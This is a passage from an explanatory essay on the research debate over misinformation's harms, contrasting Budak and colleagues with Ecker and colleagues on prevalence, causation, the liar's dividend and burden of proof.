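Talk of fakes also gives people an excuse to reject real evidence, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Trump claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at an airport near Detroit. The crowd was real, but he could rely on people knowing that fakes exist. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation as strategy*, argue that propagandists increasingly use disinformation to create uncertainty about what is true, as well as to persuade.

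Comparing people who saw a campaign with people who didn't will miss these effects, because both groups hear the news coverage. Researchers could instead randomly vary what people read about the campaign. For example, they could tell everyone the same facts about Russian posts, including that the posts reached 126 million people, but tell only half of them what share of the feed the posts made up. They could then ask both groups about their trust in elections.

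Keeping quiet about disinformation also has drawbacks. In Nature in June 2024, the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and his colleagues cited evidence that correcting false claims of election fraud raises Americans' trust in elections. Warning people about a specific falsehood may therefore help, even if vague warnings that there are many falsehoods do harm.

### Are the harms overstated or understated?

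Ecker's article and the review by Budak and colleagues appeared in the same issue but reach nearly opposite conclusions. Budak and colleagues write that public debate exaggerates how much false content people see, how far algorithms are to blame and how much social media has caused problems such as polarisation. Ecker and colleagues think sceptical researchers have read the evidence selectively, and that misinformation is a serious threat to democracy.

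The disagreement over how common misinformation is comes mostly from differing definitions. Budak and colleagues rely largely on lists of untrustworthy websites, and cite an estimate that fake news sites make up 0.1% of Americans' media diet when television is included. In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) reply that misinformation is not negligible under a reasonably inclusive definition, which could cover a misleading headline in a respected newspaper or a politician's selective use of true facts. Both sides can be right, but showing that misinformation is common under the broad definition doesn't show that all of it is as harmful as an invented story.

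Budak and Ecker also discuss different channels. Budak and colleagues limit their review to social media, and agree that politicians and television spread falsehoods to large audiences with harmful results. One of Ecker's main examples is the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 US election. In a July 2023 survey, almost 40% of Americans and almost 70% of Republicans did not accept the result as legitimate. This is good evidence that a falsehood can have large consequences. But the president himself was making the claim and television carried it, so it is hard to tell from the survey what bots or feed algorithms added.

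#### Symptom or cause

Researchers disagree about whether misinformation changes what people do. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, accept that it shapes which false beliefs people hold, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But they argue that mistrust and polarisation lead people both to accept such claims and to refuse vaccines. On this view, a mistrustful parent who had never heard the claim about autism would find another reason to refuse.

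Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) reply in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that mistrust makes people believe false claims, and that those claims can deepen mistrust. In their 2024 article, Tay and colleagues compared misinformation to a match, which we say caused a fire even though the fire also needed oxygen.

Disinformation can contribute to an outcome that also has an underlying cause, but that doesn't show how much difference it makes. Removing a false claim achieves little if the people who miss it find a substitute, and the evidence on how often they do is mixed. Parler's users replaced the site with others. But Tay and colleagues cite a study that used differences in the channel numbers of American cable stations, which affect how many people watch them. It found that exposure to unreliable television news reduced social distancing early in the Covid-19 pandemic,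 so people who missed that news evidently did not all find the same message elsewhere. This supports a causal effect of misleading news, though not of social media.

#### Who has to prove what

Budak and colleagues want people who blame social media for broad social harms to provide causal evidence. They warn that without it, governments and platforms may work on the wrong problem. They think questions about the total effect of social media on society are "probably unanswerable". Ecker and colleagues object to treating uncertainty as a reason to wait. They note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades arguing that it was premature to act.

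The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair, because researchers had found that smoking greatly increased the risk of lung cancer, while most experiments on social media have found small average effects or none. Budak and colleagues' position also has a weakness, because experiments too small to detect a half-point shift in votes can't show that elections are safe.

How much proof is enough depends on the proposed action, so more data will not settle it. Ecker and his co-authors favour mostly mild measures, such as prompts to think about accuracy, short delays before sharing and advance warnings about common tricks. Budak and colleagues want platforms to release more data, run experiments with outside researchers and be held accountable for how they serve the small groups who see the most extreme material. These proposals are easy to combine, and Nickl, Sultan and colleagues (2025), in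 *Global Crisis or Overblown Problem?*, conclude that the two camps have fewer genuine disagreements than it seems. A useless prompt wastes a few seconds of users' time. Deleting posts or annulling an election takes away the speech or votes of people who may have done nothing wrong, so it requires much stronger evidence of harm.
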